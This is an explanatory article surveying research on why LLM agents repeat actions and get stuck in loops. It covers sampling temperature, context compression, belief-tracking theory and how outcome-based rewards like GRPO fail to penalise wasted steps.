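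In the other response, the student was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. The teacher recovered in all five greedy continuations that started from the first contradiction. Later, the student got stuck listing the same sums, and when the researchers gave the teacher the text up to that point, all of its greedy continuations got stuck too. This is only one example, but it suggests that a history full of loops can make a model loop when it wouldn't have started on its own.

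*Circular Reasoning*, by contrast, reports no significant link between a model's size and how often it loops. Its figures look more compatible with the AIME results when the two types of loop are separated. Among the three Qwen3 reasoning models, repeated statements fell from 10.4 to 4.3 percent of responses between the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, while loops of digits rose from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. Larger models may be better at avoiding circular arguments but no better at avoiding loops of digits. Repeated statements seem more similar than loops of digits to an agent's repeated actions.

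### Why a higher temperature helps and why it isn't a cure

*Temperature* controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and as *T* approaches 0 the choice becomes greedy. Applying this formula to whole actions in the coding example gives the following probabilities.

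| Temperature | Learner reruns the test | Learner makes the correct edit | Perfect learner makes the correct edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 breaks the loop, because the agent no longer reruns the test nine times out of ten. But it still chooses the correct edit only 14 percent of the time, and no temperature can raise that above one in six, the chance of picking it at random from the six actions. If every wrong choice led back to the same decision, the learner would need about seven attempts on average at *T* = 1, while a perfect learner would need fewer than two, and fewer still at a lower temperature.

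The star puzzles show the same thing. In the version with a hard choice at the hub and some exploration in the training walks, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. In the version with small persistent errors, the model averaged 29.56 steps and the perfect learner 29.92, so random sampling fixed nearly all of the problem. Sampling works well when the learned probabilities are almost right and the only problem is one action's slight lead over the others. When the correct action has far too little probability, sampling stops the model from looping, but the model still takes many more steps than a perfect learner.

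Randomness also hurts performance on tasks that need precision, and it doesn't reliably break even simple loops. On LoopBench, loops of digits persisted at temperature 1. For an agent, randomness is riskier in tool calls than in reasoning text, because a random slip in a tool call can change a file or submit an order, whereas the model can correct a slip in its reasoning in the next sentence.

### From repeated text to repeated actions

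*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeating a choice makes a model more likely to choose it again. The models chose among ten buttons with different average rewards, given a written history of earlier presses. The researchers repeated the last press in that history up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, picked the most frequent button in the history 96 percent of the time, even when its average reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version picked it 14 percent of the time.

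The larger model instead settled early on the best button it had tried. In a version with 20 buttons, it tried only about 45 percent of them in 50 presses. Models' written reasoning about the task was right 87 percent of the time, but in 64 percent of those cases they still took the action that had looked best so far. So an agent may write a sensible plan and then not follow it. The buttons are a synthetic task without tools, though, and the models improved sharply with size, so large models may not copy their past actions as small ones do.

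Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied attention in agents in richer environments. When a model writes its next turn, each token draws heavily on tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier turns, as if the model were filling in a template. As the history grows, the share of attention going to the model's earlier turns increases, while the share going to the environment's responses stays about the same.

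Across eight environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 when it saw only the last six turns. GPT-4o-mini's average differed much less, at 64.6 with the full history and 66.0 with the last six turns, and it did better on ALFWorld with the full history. Wan and colleagues interpret the pattern as imitation, but they measured attention and task scores, not repeated calls. Chen and colleagues found that the same model looped more when it had to rely on summaries, so shortening the history can also cause repetition.

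### When a failed action changes nothing

Unlike a model that only writes text, an agent gets new input from its environment after each action. This ought to help break a loop, but a failed action often adds almost nothing. Suppose a web agent clicks a button that doesn't exist and the page doesn't change. The next input contains the same task, history and page, plus a record of the click. The model will try something else if it treats that record as evidence against the button, but if it treats the record as a pattern to continue, the failed click makes another click more likely.

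Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied this with the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions and can move only when certain others are in the right position. The agent doesn't know these rules and has 20 steps to move the target part. In trials with a real robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved 80 percent of the puzzles whatever kind of input it received. It reached that level after 11 steps with ordinary camera images and after 15 with an exact written description of the parts. It was odd that o1 took longer with the description, because it misread the outcome of only 5 percent of its actions from the description, compared with about 22 percent from the images.

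With ten trials per type of input, the difference could easily be due to chance. So the researchers moved to a simulation with GPT-4o, where they could add errors deliberately. After each action, the software reported the opposite of the true outcome with a fixed probability. These false reports didn't change the puzzle itself. The researchers ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates between 0 and 60 percent.

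GPT-4o solved 23.3 percent of the puzzles when the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked at roughly two thirds, about 2.85 times as high, when 40 percent of the reports were false, and declined at higher error rates. With accurate reports, about 80 percent of trials contained a repeated sequence of at least three actions. That share was lowest at the 40 percent error rate, where it was about a quarter lower. Success and looping had a correlation of −0.69.

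Zenkri and Brock think that accurate reports may have sustained the loops, because an agent that repeatedly failed to move a part kept seeing the same state. False reports changed the input and could break the loop. They present this as a plausible mechanism because they didn't test whether reducing looping on its own would increase success.

GPT-4o did best when 40 percent of the reports on its actions were false. At 50 percent, a report would carry no information about whether the action had worked, and at 40 percent it carries very little. This suggests that GPT-4o was making poor use of accurate feedback. In a puzzle with four parts and 20 attempts, almost any variety in the choice of actions may help. False reports would probably do more harm in a task where the agent needs accurate results, such as debugging a program. The models tested were also much less capable than those of late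 2026.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in agents with tools. They ran agents on WebArena's copies of websites and searched the logs for repeated actions. They checked by hand that the agent's invalid actions, not a broken website, had caused the repetition. They then saved a snapshot of the history at the third repetition, and in further cases at the sixth, and asked other models for the next action at temperature 0. In one snapshot, an agent looking for an old order has clicked a nonexistent link three times, each time giving a new explanation of why the order must be on another page.

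A model scored 2 if it recognised the repetition and tried something else, 1 if it changed course without mentioning the repetition, and 0 if it repeated the action. For several of the models, the table shows the share of snapshots that scored 0.

| Model | Continued the repetition |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
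| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 59.1% |

Even the best model in the table repeated a useless action in more than a fifth of the snapshots. Model size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, unlike in the button task. Another model, o4-mini, did the scoring. It agreed with human raters about 76 percent of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark, so gaps of two or three points between models mean little.

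These results show that a model working with real web pages and actions often continues a repetition it finds in its history. They don't show how much the repetition itself contributed, because every snapshot comes from a point where some agent had already got stuck, and a model might click the missing link there even with no earlier clicks in view. Testing each snapshot again with the repeated steps removed would show how often a model makes the same choice without them.

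## How lost history and mistaken beliefs keep an agent circling

Deleting an earlier call from an agent's history shows whether the record of that call encourages or discourages a repeat. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on CodeGym. They rebuilt 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending just before the agent's next action. One version of each history kept the agent's most recent completed call and its result, and the other left them out. The researchers sampled eight next actions from each version. The agent repeated the call 3.3 percent of the time with the record in its history and 48.8 percent without it.

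For this model, one visible record of a call mostly prevents a repeat, though self-reinforcement may still occur once the history contains many copies. Without the record, the agent had nearly the same information as when it first chose the call, and it often chose it again. In ordinary use, the software around an agent removes records like this when it shortens long histories.

### How context compression works

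A model can read only a limited amount of input, and every extra token adds time and expense. *Context compression* replaces the older part of an agent's history with something shorter. In Chen and colleagues' standard set-up, compression starts when the history exceeds an estimated 4,096 tokens. The software keeps the standing instructions, the task and the six most recent messages. The agent's own model summarizes everything in between, under an instruction to preserve exact values, results and executed actions.

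The agent then continues from the summary. When the history passes the limit again, the model summarises the old summary together with the newer steps. Anything missing from the first summary is also missing from the second, unless the agent has since recovered it.

In this set-up, Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose to 57.3 percent, from 29.0 percent with the full history. Smaller limits produced more looping, with a rate of 51.0 percent at 8,192 tokens and 64.7 percent at 2,048. At 4,096 tokens, repeats made up 24.8 percent of its actions, compared with 6.6 percent with the full history. These limits are far below what current models can read, and they force compression in tasks of about 15 steps. An agent with a much larger limit would start compressing later in its work.

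Most of the other models also looped more with summaries. The rate rose from 33.3 to 42.9 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0 to 38.5 percent for Qwen3-32B. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 21.3 to 34.3 percent across all 300 tasks, a factor of 1.6. Chen and colleagues report a 2.9-fold rise for Gemini, but they compare all of its full-history runs with only the summarised runs long enough to trigger compression, and long runs contain more loops anyway. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, looping in 44.0 percent of runs with its full history and 43.7 percent with summaries, so lost history can't explain its loops.

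### A missing record and an unused one

An agent can repeat a call because its context no longer contains the record of that call, or even though the record is still there. Chen and colleagues distinguished these cases by reconstructing Qwen3-8B's context at each step. In 25.2 percent of its runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim. In another 32.1 percent, it repeated only calls that the software had already summarised.

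They conclude that compression adds loops mainly through the summarised calls, since 25.2 percent is close to the 29.0 percent for the full-history agent. That seems right, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the full-history agent could see every earlier call and the agent with compressed history could see only its latest few in full. The second agent still repeated a visible call in nearly as many runs, which suggests that compression may also make an agent worse at using the records it still has. But its runs were also longer, at 15.0 steps compared with 12.2, which gave it more chances to repeat a call.

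Repeating a query can be a sensible choice when the earlier record is missing. If the summary has dropped an answer that the agent needs, asking again may be the only way to get it back. The extra step is then a result of the compression rather than a bad decision.

Another of the paper's experiments supports this reading. It took 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had looped and varied what the history contained about the earlier call. When the history ended before the agent first made the call, the agent made it in 73.7 percent of samples. Adding a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it left the rate nearly unchanged, at 73.9 percent. When the note also gave the result that the call would return, the rate fell to 29.0 percent. With the full record of the executed call, it was 16.5 percent. The agent apparently made the call mostly because it lacked the answer.

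The record doesn't have to be long. At a separate set of 150 looping points, the agent repeated the call 15.3 percent of the time with the original record, 17.6 percent with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 16.5 percent with that line placed inside the summary. With no record, it repeated the call 43.3 percent of the time. A good summary should therefore be able to prevent many of these loops. In practice, summaries with explicit logs of past actions did little better than ordinary ones, and one did worse:

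| What Qwen3-8B sees of its earlier steps | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Retrieval from stored history | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| Summary with a trace of executed calls | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary with a warning about past actions | 54.0% | 24.0% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% | 23.3% |
| Truncated history, no summary | 65.3% | 18.0% |

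Each type of log had only one run of 300 tasks, so differences of about five points may be noise, but none of the logs brought the loop rate close to that of the full history. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured trace of past actions gave the highest loop rate of the five compression methods, at 64.4 percent. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that agents often fail to use a record they have. But a log might also list a call without the result the agent needs, and the loop rates alone don't show whether that happened or the agent ignored a complete entry.

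The full-history agent provides the clearest evidence of records going unused, since nothing was missing from its context. Repeats made up 2.3 percent of its first five steps but 13.9 percent of steps 16 to 20. Harder tasks last longer, which accounts for some of the increase, but a record also seems to lose its effect as more text follows it. At the 150 looping points in the note experiment, the agent repeated a call 4.9 percent of the time immediately after running it, and 16.5 percent of the time by the point where the loop had occurred.

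Using records better doesn't help when the record is missing. A history in which the agent has made a call and one in which it hasn't can lead to the same compressed context. Chen and colleagues prove that if each action after compression has at least probability δ of being a repeat, given what remains in the context, then an agent that averages at most ε repeats per task can average at most ε/δ working actions after the first compression. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 1, that is five actions. Unless the software gives it a better record, such an agent can reduce its loops only by doing less.

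### What repeated compression does to recent steps

Lost facts are only part of the problem, because agents do worse even when they can easily look the facts up again. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using 147 tasks from AppWorld, where an agent can query the simulated apps again at any time. The model MiniMax-M3 both carried out the tasks and wrote the summaries.

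They compared summaries with dropping the oldest text. At limits of about 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, dropping the oldest text worked as well as summaries or slightly better. Summaries were better only at the tightest limit, where the agent solved 72.8 percent of tasks with them and 42.2 percent without. Both methods did worse than the full history. On CodeGym, however, Qwen3-8B did better with a summary than with a truncated history at 4,096 tokens, so which method is better depends on the task and the model.

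Compression mainly made agents less reliable at tasks they could still solve. Min and colleagues ran every task twice and found that, as the limit tightened, the gap widened between the share of tasks the agent solved at least once and the share it solved both times. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports the same pattern with MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, each run three times. The agents also took extra steps, often apparently to rebuild what they had lost. Most compressions did only mild harm, but a few did severe damage.

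Min and colleagues tested how summarising an agent's newest steps affects what it does next. They gave the agent different versions of the same history, sampled 24 next actions from each, and compared the mix of actions with the mix produced by the full history, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.149 when the agent saw an old summary followed by the new steps in full, 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps, and 0.289 when the new steps were missing. Summarising the new steps therefore increased the distance about 60 percent as much as leaving them out.

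The researchers also let the agent continue for up to five actions from the same state of the apps, with and without the new summary. They ran 4,640 of these continuations from 590 compression points. On the first action, the summary led to about 11 more failed or blocked actions per 100 continuations. Repeated calls rose by only 3 per 100 on the first action but by more on the second. The agent may be acting without something it had already set up, getting an error, and then redoing the earlier work.

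Summaries also made it harder for the agent to recognise that it had finished. At the last decision of completed runs, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6 percent of samples with a summary, 66.6 percent with the full history and 77.2 percent with the oldest text removed. Any steps an agent takes after the task is done are almost certainly wasted.

Min and colleagues didn't establish whether the summaries omitted the relevant information, distorted it, or included it in a form the agent failed to use, and their results fit the first and last explanations equally well.

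### Estimating what the agent can't see

An agent with a complete history of what happened still has to infer what is true now, and it can get this wrong even when the history contains every relevant fact. A *partially observable Markov decision process* models this problem mathematically. In this model, the agent's belief *b* assigns each possible state *s* a probability, *b*(*s*), based on the history so far.

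After the agent takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, an ideal reasoner would update the belief by Bayes' rule:

new *b*(*s*) = *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *a*)

Here *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of that observation if *s* is the true state. *P*(*o* | *a*) is its probability averaged over all states, weighted by the current belief.

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a number-guessing task that illustrates this. Suppose the secret number has three different digits between 1 and 5, which allows 60 possibilities. After each guess, the agent learns how many of the guessed digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

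The secret number is 453, and the agent first guesses 123. It learns that one digit is in the right place and that the other two aren't in the number. Only six numbers fit: 145, 154, 425, 453, 524 and 543. Each had a probability of 1/60 at the start. This feedback was certain if the secret was one of the six and impossible otherwise, so its probability was 6/60, or 0.1. Bayes' rule gives each of the six a new probability of (1 × 1/60)/0.1 = 1/6.

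Suppose the agent now guesses 145 and learns that two of its digits are in the number but in the wrong place. That leaves 453 and 524, with a probability of 1/2 each. An exact repeat gives an ideal reasoner no new information in this game, so if the agent had guessed 123 again instead, it would have received the same answer and the six probabilities would have stayed at 1/6.

Zou and colleagues measure progress with a *potential*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the truth:

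Ψ(*b*) = −log *b*(*s*\*)

where *s*\* is the true state. In the example, using natural logarithms, the potential falls from 4.09 to 1.79 after the first guess and to 0.69 after the second. It reaches 0 when the agent is certain of the right answer. The agent can't calculate its own potential, because that would require knowing the truth.

Now suppose the agent misreads the second answer and gives 453 a probability of only 5 percent. Its potential rises to 3.00, higher than before the guess. The guess was reasonable and the feedback was accurate, but the agent is now further from the truth. Its next guesses will probably test the wrong numbers, and it may misread those answers too.

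### The belief trap region

Zou and colleagues give conditions under which such errors stop an agent from making progress. To define the *update error* at a belief, they take the agent's potential after its own update, subtract the potential that Bayes' rule would have produced from the same belief, and average the difference over the actions the agent might take and the answers it might get. For the one answer in the misreading above, the difference is 3.00 − 0.69, or about 2.30.

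Their central assumption is that this error grows as the agent gets further from the truth. There are constants *m* > 0, *c*₀ ≥ 0 and *U*₀ ≥ 0 such that, whenever Ψ(*b*) ≥ *U*₀,

update error ≥ *m*Ψ(*b*) − *c*₀.

According to Theorem 1, once an agent's potential reaches a threshold *U*, its expected potential after each further step is at least as high as before the step, so on average it makes no progress. Zou and colleagues call a set of beliefs with this property a *belief trap region*.

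An agent's expected progress in one step equals what an ideal reasoner would learn from its action, minus the agent's update error. If every possible answer has a probability of at least η, whatever the true state is, Bayes' rule can multiply the probability of the truth by at most 1/η. An ideal reasoner can therefore lower the potential by at most log(1/η) per step. The update error, however, keeps growing with the potential, and once *m*Ψ − *c*₀ reaches log(1/η), it cancels out anything the agent could learn.

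To put numbers on this, take η = 0.1, *m* = 0.5 and *c*₀ = 1. The most that one answer can teach is log 10, or 2.30. The update error is at least that large once the potential reaches 6.6, when the agent gives the truth a probability of about 0.14 percent. The paper's own threshold comes from looser bounds and is much higher:

*U* = max{*U*₀, (Ψ₁\* + *B* + *c*₀)/*m*}, with *B* = 2(*L* log(1/η) + 1/η)

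Here Ψ₁\* is the starting potential of an ideal reasoner, and *L* limits how sharply the agent's choice of action can change with its belief. With *L* = 1 and a starting potential of 4.09, *U* is about 59, which corresponds to a probability below 10⁻²⁵. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so an agent could get stuck long before that.

The theorem's conclusion is largely built into its assumptions. If errors grow without limit as the agent gets further from the truth, and the agent can learn only a limited amount from each answer, then progress has to stop at some point. The proof doesn't show that language models make errors of this kind.

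The assumption about answers also excludes some simple tasks from the proof, including the number-guessing game, where an agent can still get stuck. In that game, each answer is impossible under many of the candidates, so one answer can eliminate all of those candidates at once. An ideal reasoner that gave the truth a tiny probability could therefore become certain of it in a single step.

The claim that the agent stays trapped also has a gap. The proof shows only that the *expected* potential doesn't fall while the agent is above the threshold. A lucky answer could take a particular agent below the threshold, where the argument no longer applies. So the theorem supports the claim that a trapped agent makes no progress on average at its next step, but not the claim that it can never escape.

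A second part of Theorem 1 puts an upper bound on how many steps the agent takes to reach the threshold. Under stronger conditions, the gap between the agent's potential and an ideal reasoner's grows by a factor of at least 1 + *m* per step on average. One condition is that the ideal reasoner also stays very unsure of the truth until the agent reaches the threshold. With the numbers above, the ideal reasoner's potential would have to stay above 51, but it starts at 4.09 in a puzzle with 60 equally likely answers. The idea that errors compound is useful, but the bound tells us little about small puzzles. A second theorem in the paper shows how a long run of unproductive steps at the end can make the credit for earlier useful steps negative in training.

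### Do errors really grow with distance from the truth?

Nobody can read a language model's belief directly, so Zou and colleagues tested the growth assumption on a task in which the agent states its estimate at every turn. The agent has to infer how much a user cares about various film attributes, such as plot quality, by asking which of two films the user prefers. After each answer, it writes a new list of numerical weights.

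The researchers used the squared distance between the agent's weights and the true ones as a stand-in for the potential. For Bayes' rule, they substituted a standard formula that corrects the weights in proportion to how surprising the answer was. The update error was the difference between the agent's distance from the truth and the formula's after the same answer.

They collected more than 150,000 such updates from Qwen2.5 models, grouped them by distance from the truth, and fitted a straight line to the 10th percentile of the error in each group. The line sloped upwards for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, with a slope of 0.097 for one and 0.466 for the other. Even the smaller errors therefore tended to grow with distance, as the assumption requires.

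This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers chose the starting point of each line, *U*₀, to cover the region where they saw large deviations. The flatter line starts at a distance of 10 but stays below zero until about 31, so it doesn't guarantee any error between those values. The evidence also comes from one task and one family of models, and squared distance isn't the quantity in the theorem. It supports the general idea that agents with worse estimates make worse updates, but it doesn't establish the constants needed to locate a trap.

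### Weak questions and weak updates

An agent that often gets stuck may not learn better habits in training. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one reason in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. The agent needs two skills. *Action selection* is choosing actions that bring in useful information, and *belief tracking* is drawing the right conclusions from the results.

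The guessing game shows the difference between action selection and belief tracking. After the first answer, 451 can't be the secret, but it is a better second guess than any of the six remaining candidates. Its possible answers would divide the candidates into five groups, while guessing any candidate would divide them into four. Choosing 451 is good action selection, and working out that the answer leaves only 453 is belief tracking.

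Learning to ask good questions and learning to update beliefs from the answers depend on each other. If an agent asks a good question but misreads the answer, it still fails, so an outcome reward does not reinforce the good question. If it asks poor questions, it gets few useful answers from which to learn to update its beliefs. Zou and colleagues use the term *information self-locking* for the resulting state, in which both skills are weak and neither improves much.

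They looked for it while training Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks with an outcome reward. One was a preference task. In one version of it, the agent picks two items and the attributes on which the user should compare them. A question counted as informative if each item was better than the other on at least one chosen attribute, since any user would prefer an item that was better on all of them. In the other task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and chooses a diagnosis from a fixed list. Action selection was scored by how many new clinical facts each question brought out, so asking again for a known fact scored zero.

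In both tasks, the reward rose during training, but the agent's questions didn't become more informative, and in some cases they became less so. Its belief tracking improved only slightly.

Next, the researchers kept the questions and answers the same but replaced the agent's updates with those of a fixed rule or a stronger model. The link between informative questions and reward became considerably stronger. Because only the updates had changed, this is good evidence that poor updating had been hiding the value of good questions.

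They tested the other direction by replacing every answer from the patient with "Unknown". This reduced the agent's accuracy from 41.25 to 30.50 percent before training, and from 61.00 to 55.50 percent after training, about half as large a drop. Training raised accuracy by about 20 points with real answers and by 25 points with every answer replaced, so the improvement didn't depend on learning anything from the patient. The trained agent also stuck to its first judgement more often, with a consistency score of 92.8 compared with 78.7 before training.

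The agent may simply have become better at diagnosing from the opening description. This helps when the description contains enough information, but is a problem when the answer depends on what the patient says next.

The same study found a more practical version in a simulated telecom help desk, where both the agent and the customer could make repairs. Under ordinary outcome-based training, a Qwen2.5-14B agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, and the reward rose early on, but tasks that required the agent's own tools remained hard, and the agent was getting less practice with those tools.

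Theorem 3.4 in the paper puts the mutual dependence into mathematical form. Here the measure of belief quality is the probability of the truth itself, not its negative logarithm, so higher is better. *I* is the total amount by which that probability would rise if an ideal reasoner chose questions as the agent does and updated by Bayes' rule. *C* is the sum of all the increases in the agent's own belief in the truth. When both are small, a single training update of size *r* can improve them by at most roughly

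- *r*α*C* for *I*, through changes to action selection, and
- *r*(β₁*I* + β₂*C*) for *C*, through changes to belief tracking,

where α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the task. If belief tracking is half as good, the most that the agent's questions can improve in one update is also halved. With no belief tracking at all, the bound on improving the questions is essentially zero.

These bounds limit how quickly the agent can escape, but small improvements can still add up over many updates. The bounds also rest on strong assumptions, including that the harm from bad updates doesn't depend on which question the agent asked. A confusing question could plausibly lead to worse mistakes than a clear one. The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, but they mostly involve models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

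### Beliefs that stand still, cycle or drift

A mistaken or incomplete belief can make an agent repeat itself in different ways. Luo and colleagues distinguish three patterns of belief trapping in the written record their software keeps. The record lists the relevant objects, their conditions and the relations between them, and the software marks one unresolved item as the current focus.

To compare two versions of the record, the software calculates the share of entries that appear in only one of them. Once it has detected that an agent is trapped, it checks for the patterns in this order:

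- In a *static* trap, the latest step has left the whole record almost unchanged.
- In a *cycle*, the part of the record that bears on the current item keeps returning to a version from two or more steps earlier.
- In *drift*, the record as a whole is changing, but the part that bears on the current item isn't.

In the kitchen example, suppose the record lists only where things are. Although Run B goes back and forth between two empty cupboards, its beliefs are static, because looking again doesn't change any entry. An agent that keeps taking the mug out of cupboard 3 and putting it back is in a cycle, because the mug's recorded location alternates. An agent that notes every plate and spoon in the first two cupboards without opening the others is drifting.

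This helps explain why cycles dominated in ALFWorld, drift on RCA-100 and static traps in medical diagnosis. An agent in a simulated house can undo its physical actions, so it can easily return to an earlier state. On RCA-100, the agent has many sources of information and can keep learning new things that don't help with the current item. Drift was also the most common pattern on LOCA-Bench, a set of long practical tasks. A medical question that doesn't separate the possible illnesses leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. Luo and colleagues offer these explanations as interpretations and did not test them separately.

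Errors in the record also matter more in some tasks than in others. The software checks each update for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. When the researchers turned this check off, Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 88.8 to 73.9 percent. On medical diagnosis, accuracy fell by less than one point for each of the three models they tried. The researchers measured success, not how often the agents circled. The difference between the tasks makes sense because an agent's actions in a simulated house keep changing the facts it has recorded, while a patient's illness stays the same during the interview.

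## Why a reward at the end of the task does not single out wasted steps

In the kitchen example, run B takes twice as many steps as run A, but both get an outcome reward of 1. Training on that reward can leave B's six extra looks in place for two reasons. First, if the agent has steps to spare, the extra looks may not change its chance of getting the mug to the table. The reward then does nothing to discourage them, however much data is used in training. Second, if the looks do lower the agent's chance of success, training should discourage them, but the final score alone may not be enough to identify which steps made failure more likely.

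### What a wasted step costs

Training methods score an action against what the agent usually achieves. The *value* of a state, *V*(*s*), is the average final reward the agent gets when it continues from that state. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average when the agent first takes action *a* and then continues as usual. The *advantage* of the action is the difference, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

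Take an agent without memory, whose next choice depends only on the current state, and give it no step limit. Suppose one of its actions earns no reward and leads straight back to *s*. Afterwards the agent's prospects are the same as before, except for the delay. Many methods account for delay with a *discount factor* γ, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. So *Q*(*s*, *a*) = γ*V*(*s*), and

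*A*(*s*, *a*) = γ*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s*) = −(1 − γ)*V*(*s*).

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the advantage is exactly zero. At γ = 0.99, it is minus one hundredth of the state's value.

Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test. It reruns the test 50 percent of the time, which changes nothing. It makes the correct edit and succeeds 30 percent of the time, and it makes a fatal edit and fails 20 percent of the time. Without discounting, the state's value is *V* = 0.5*V* + 0.3, so *V* = 0.6. The correct edit has an advantage of +0.4, the fatal edit −0.6, and the rerun 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the rerun's advantage is about −0.006, still far smaller in magnitude than that of either edit.

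Training will make the fatal edit rarer, so *V* will rise towards 1 and the advantage of the correct edit, 1 − *V*, will shrink towards zero. Once the agent never makes the fatal edit, it always succeeds eventually, and the correct edit has no advantage over the rerun. Further training on this reward then does not teach the agent to rerun the test less often. An agent that reruns it nine times out of ten takes ten steps on average instead of one, and it gets the same reward.

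Discounting is a poor way to penalize wasted steps. The penalty is proportional to *V*, so it is smallest when the agent is least likely to succeed. If the agent in run C would never try cupboard 3, *V* is zero and further looks add no penalty. Discounting also penalizes useful steps as much as wasted ones. At γ = 0.99, a success after 64 turns is worth only about 0.53, even if the agent needed every turn. Some developers don't discount at all. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), a system for training agents over several turns, sets γ to 1.

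### When a repeat lowers the chance of success

Under a step budget, a wasted step puts the agent at a disadvantage, because the agent returns to the same state with one fewer step left. How much this matters depends on how many steps remain.

Suppose an agent in the kitchen looks for the mug by opening one of the four cupboards at random each time, and forgets which ones it has already opened. It needs three steps to deliver the mug after finding it, so the budget of 20 steps allows 17 looks. With *n* looks left, its chance of success is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. Looking into an empty cupboard lowers that chance by 0.25 × 0.75ⁿ⁻¹.

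| Looks left | Chance of success | Cost of one look into an empty cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.2% | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 94.4% | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 76.3% | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 43.8% | 18.8 points |
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0 points |

A wasted step early in a task has almost no effect on the final reward if the turn limit is generous. The experiments in *RAGEN* allowed at most five turns, so a single wasted turn used up a fifth of the limit. Longer tasks often have much looser limits.

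The derivation also assumed an agent without memory, but a language agent reads its own history, which contains one more copy of the call after each repeat. If *h* is the history before the repeat and *h*′ the history after it, the repeat's advantage without discounting is *V*(*h*′) − *V*(*h*), which need not be zero. If extra copies make further repetition more likely, as in the small models that repeated their own sentences, *h*′ is worse than *h* and the advantage is negative. Without a step limit, this requires some chance that the agent never leaves the loop, but with one, it is enough that the agent might run out of steps.

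A repeated query can also have a positive advantage. If context compression has removed an answer that the agent needs, asking again restores it. An outcome reward can therefore contain some information about which repeats do harm, but that information is hard to extract.

### One score for every step in a run

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method that estimates advantages by running the agent several times on the same task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give its formula for run *i* in a group of *G* runs with rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G:

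*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)) / std(*R*₁, …, *R*_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. The four kitchen runs have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation with *G* − 1 in place of *G* gets ±0.87.)

The method then applies this one number to the whole run. In the version that *Self-Credit* (2026) describes, every token the model wrote, in both its reasoning and its actions, gets the run's advantage.

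| Run | Advantage of every step | Useful steps | Wasted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 6 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 17 |
| D | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Run B's six wasted looks get the same reinforcement as the step in which it finds the mug. Run C's looks into cupboards 1, 2 and 4, which each ruled out a place, get the same penalty as the 17 pointless looks that followed. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) identifies the same two errors, reinforcing wasted steps and penalizing useful ones, in agent training generally. (The table leaves out D's last step, in which it gives up.)

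The problem is worse at the third look. All four runs begin with cupboards 1 and 2, so for those looks the two positive advantages cancel the two negative ones. At the third look, run A opens cupboard 3, run B goes back to cupboard 1, and runs C and D open cupboard 4. An update on this group raises the chance that the agent returns to a cupboard it knows is empty as much as the chance that it opens cupboard 3. It also makes the agent less likely to open cupboard 4, which was a sensible thing to try.

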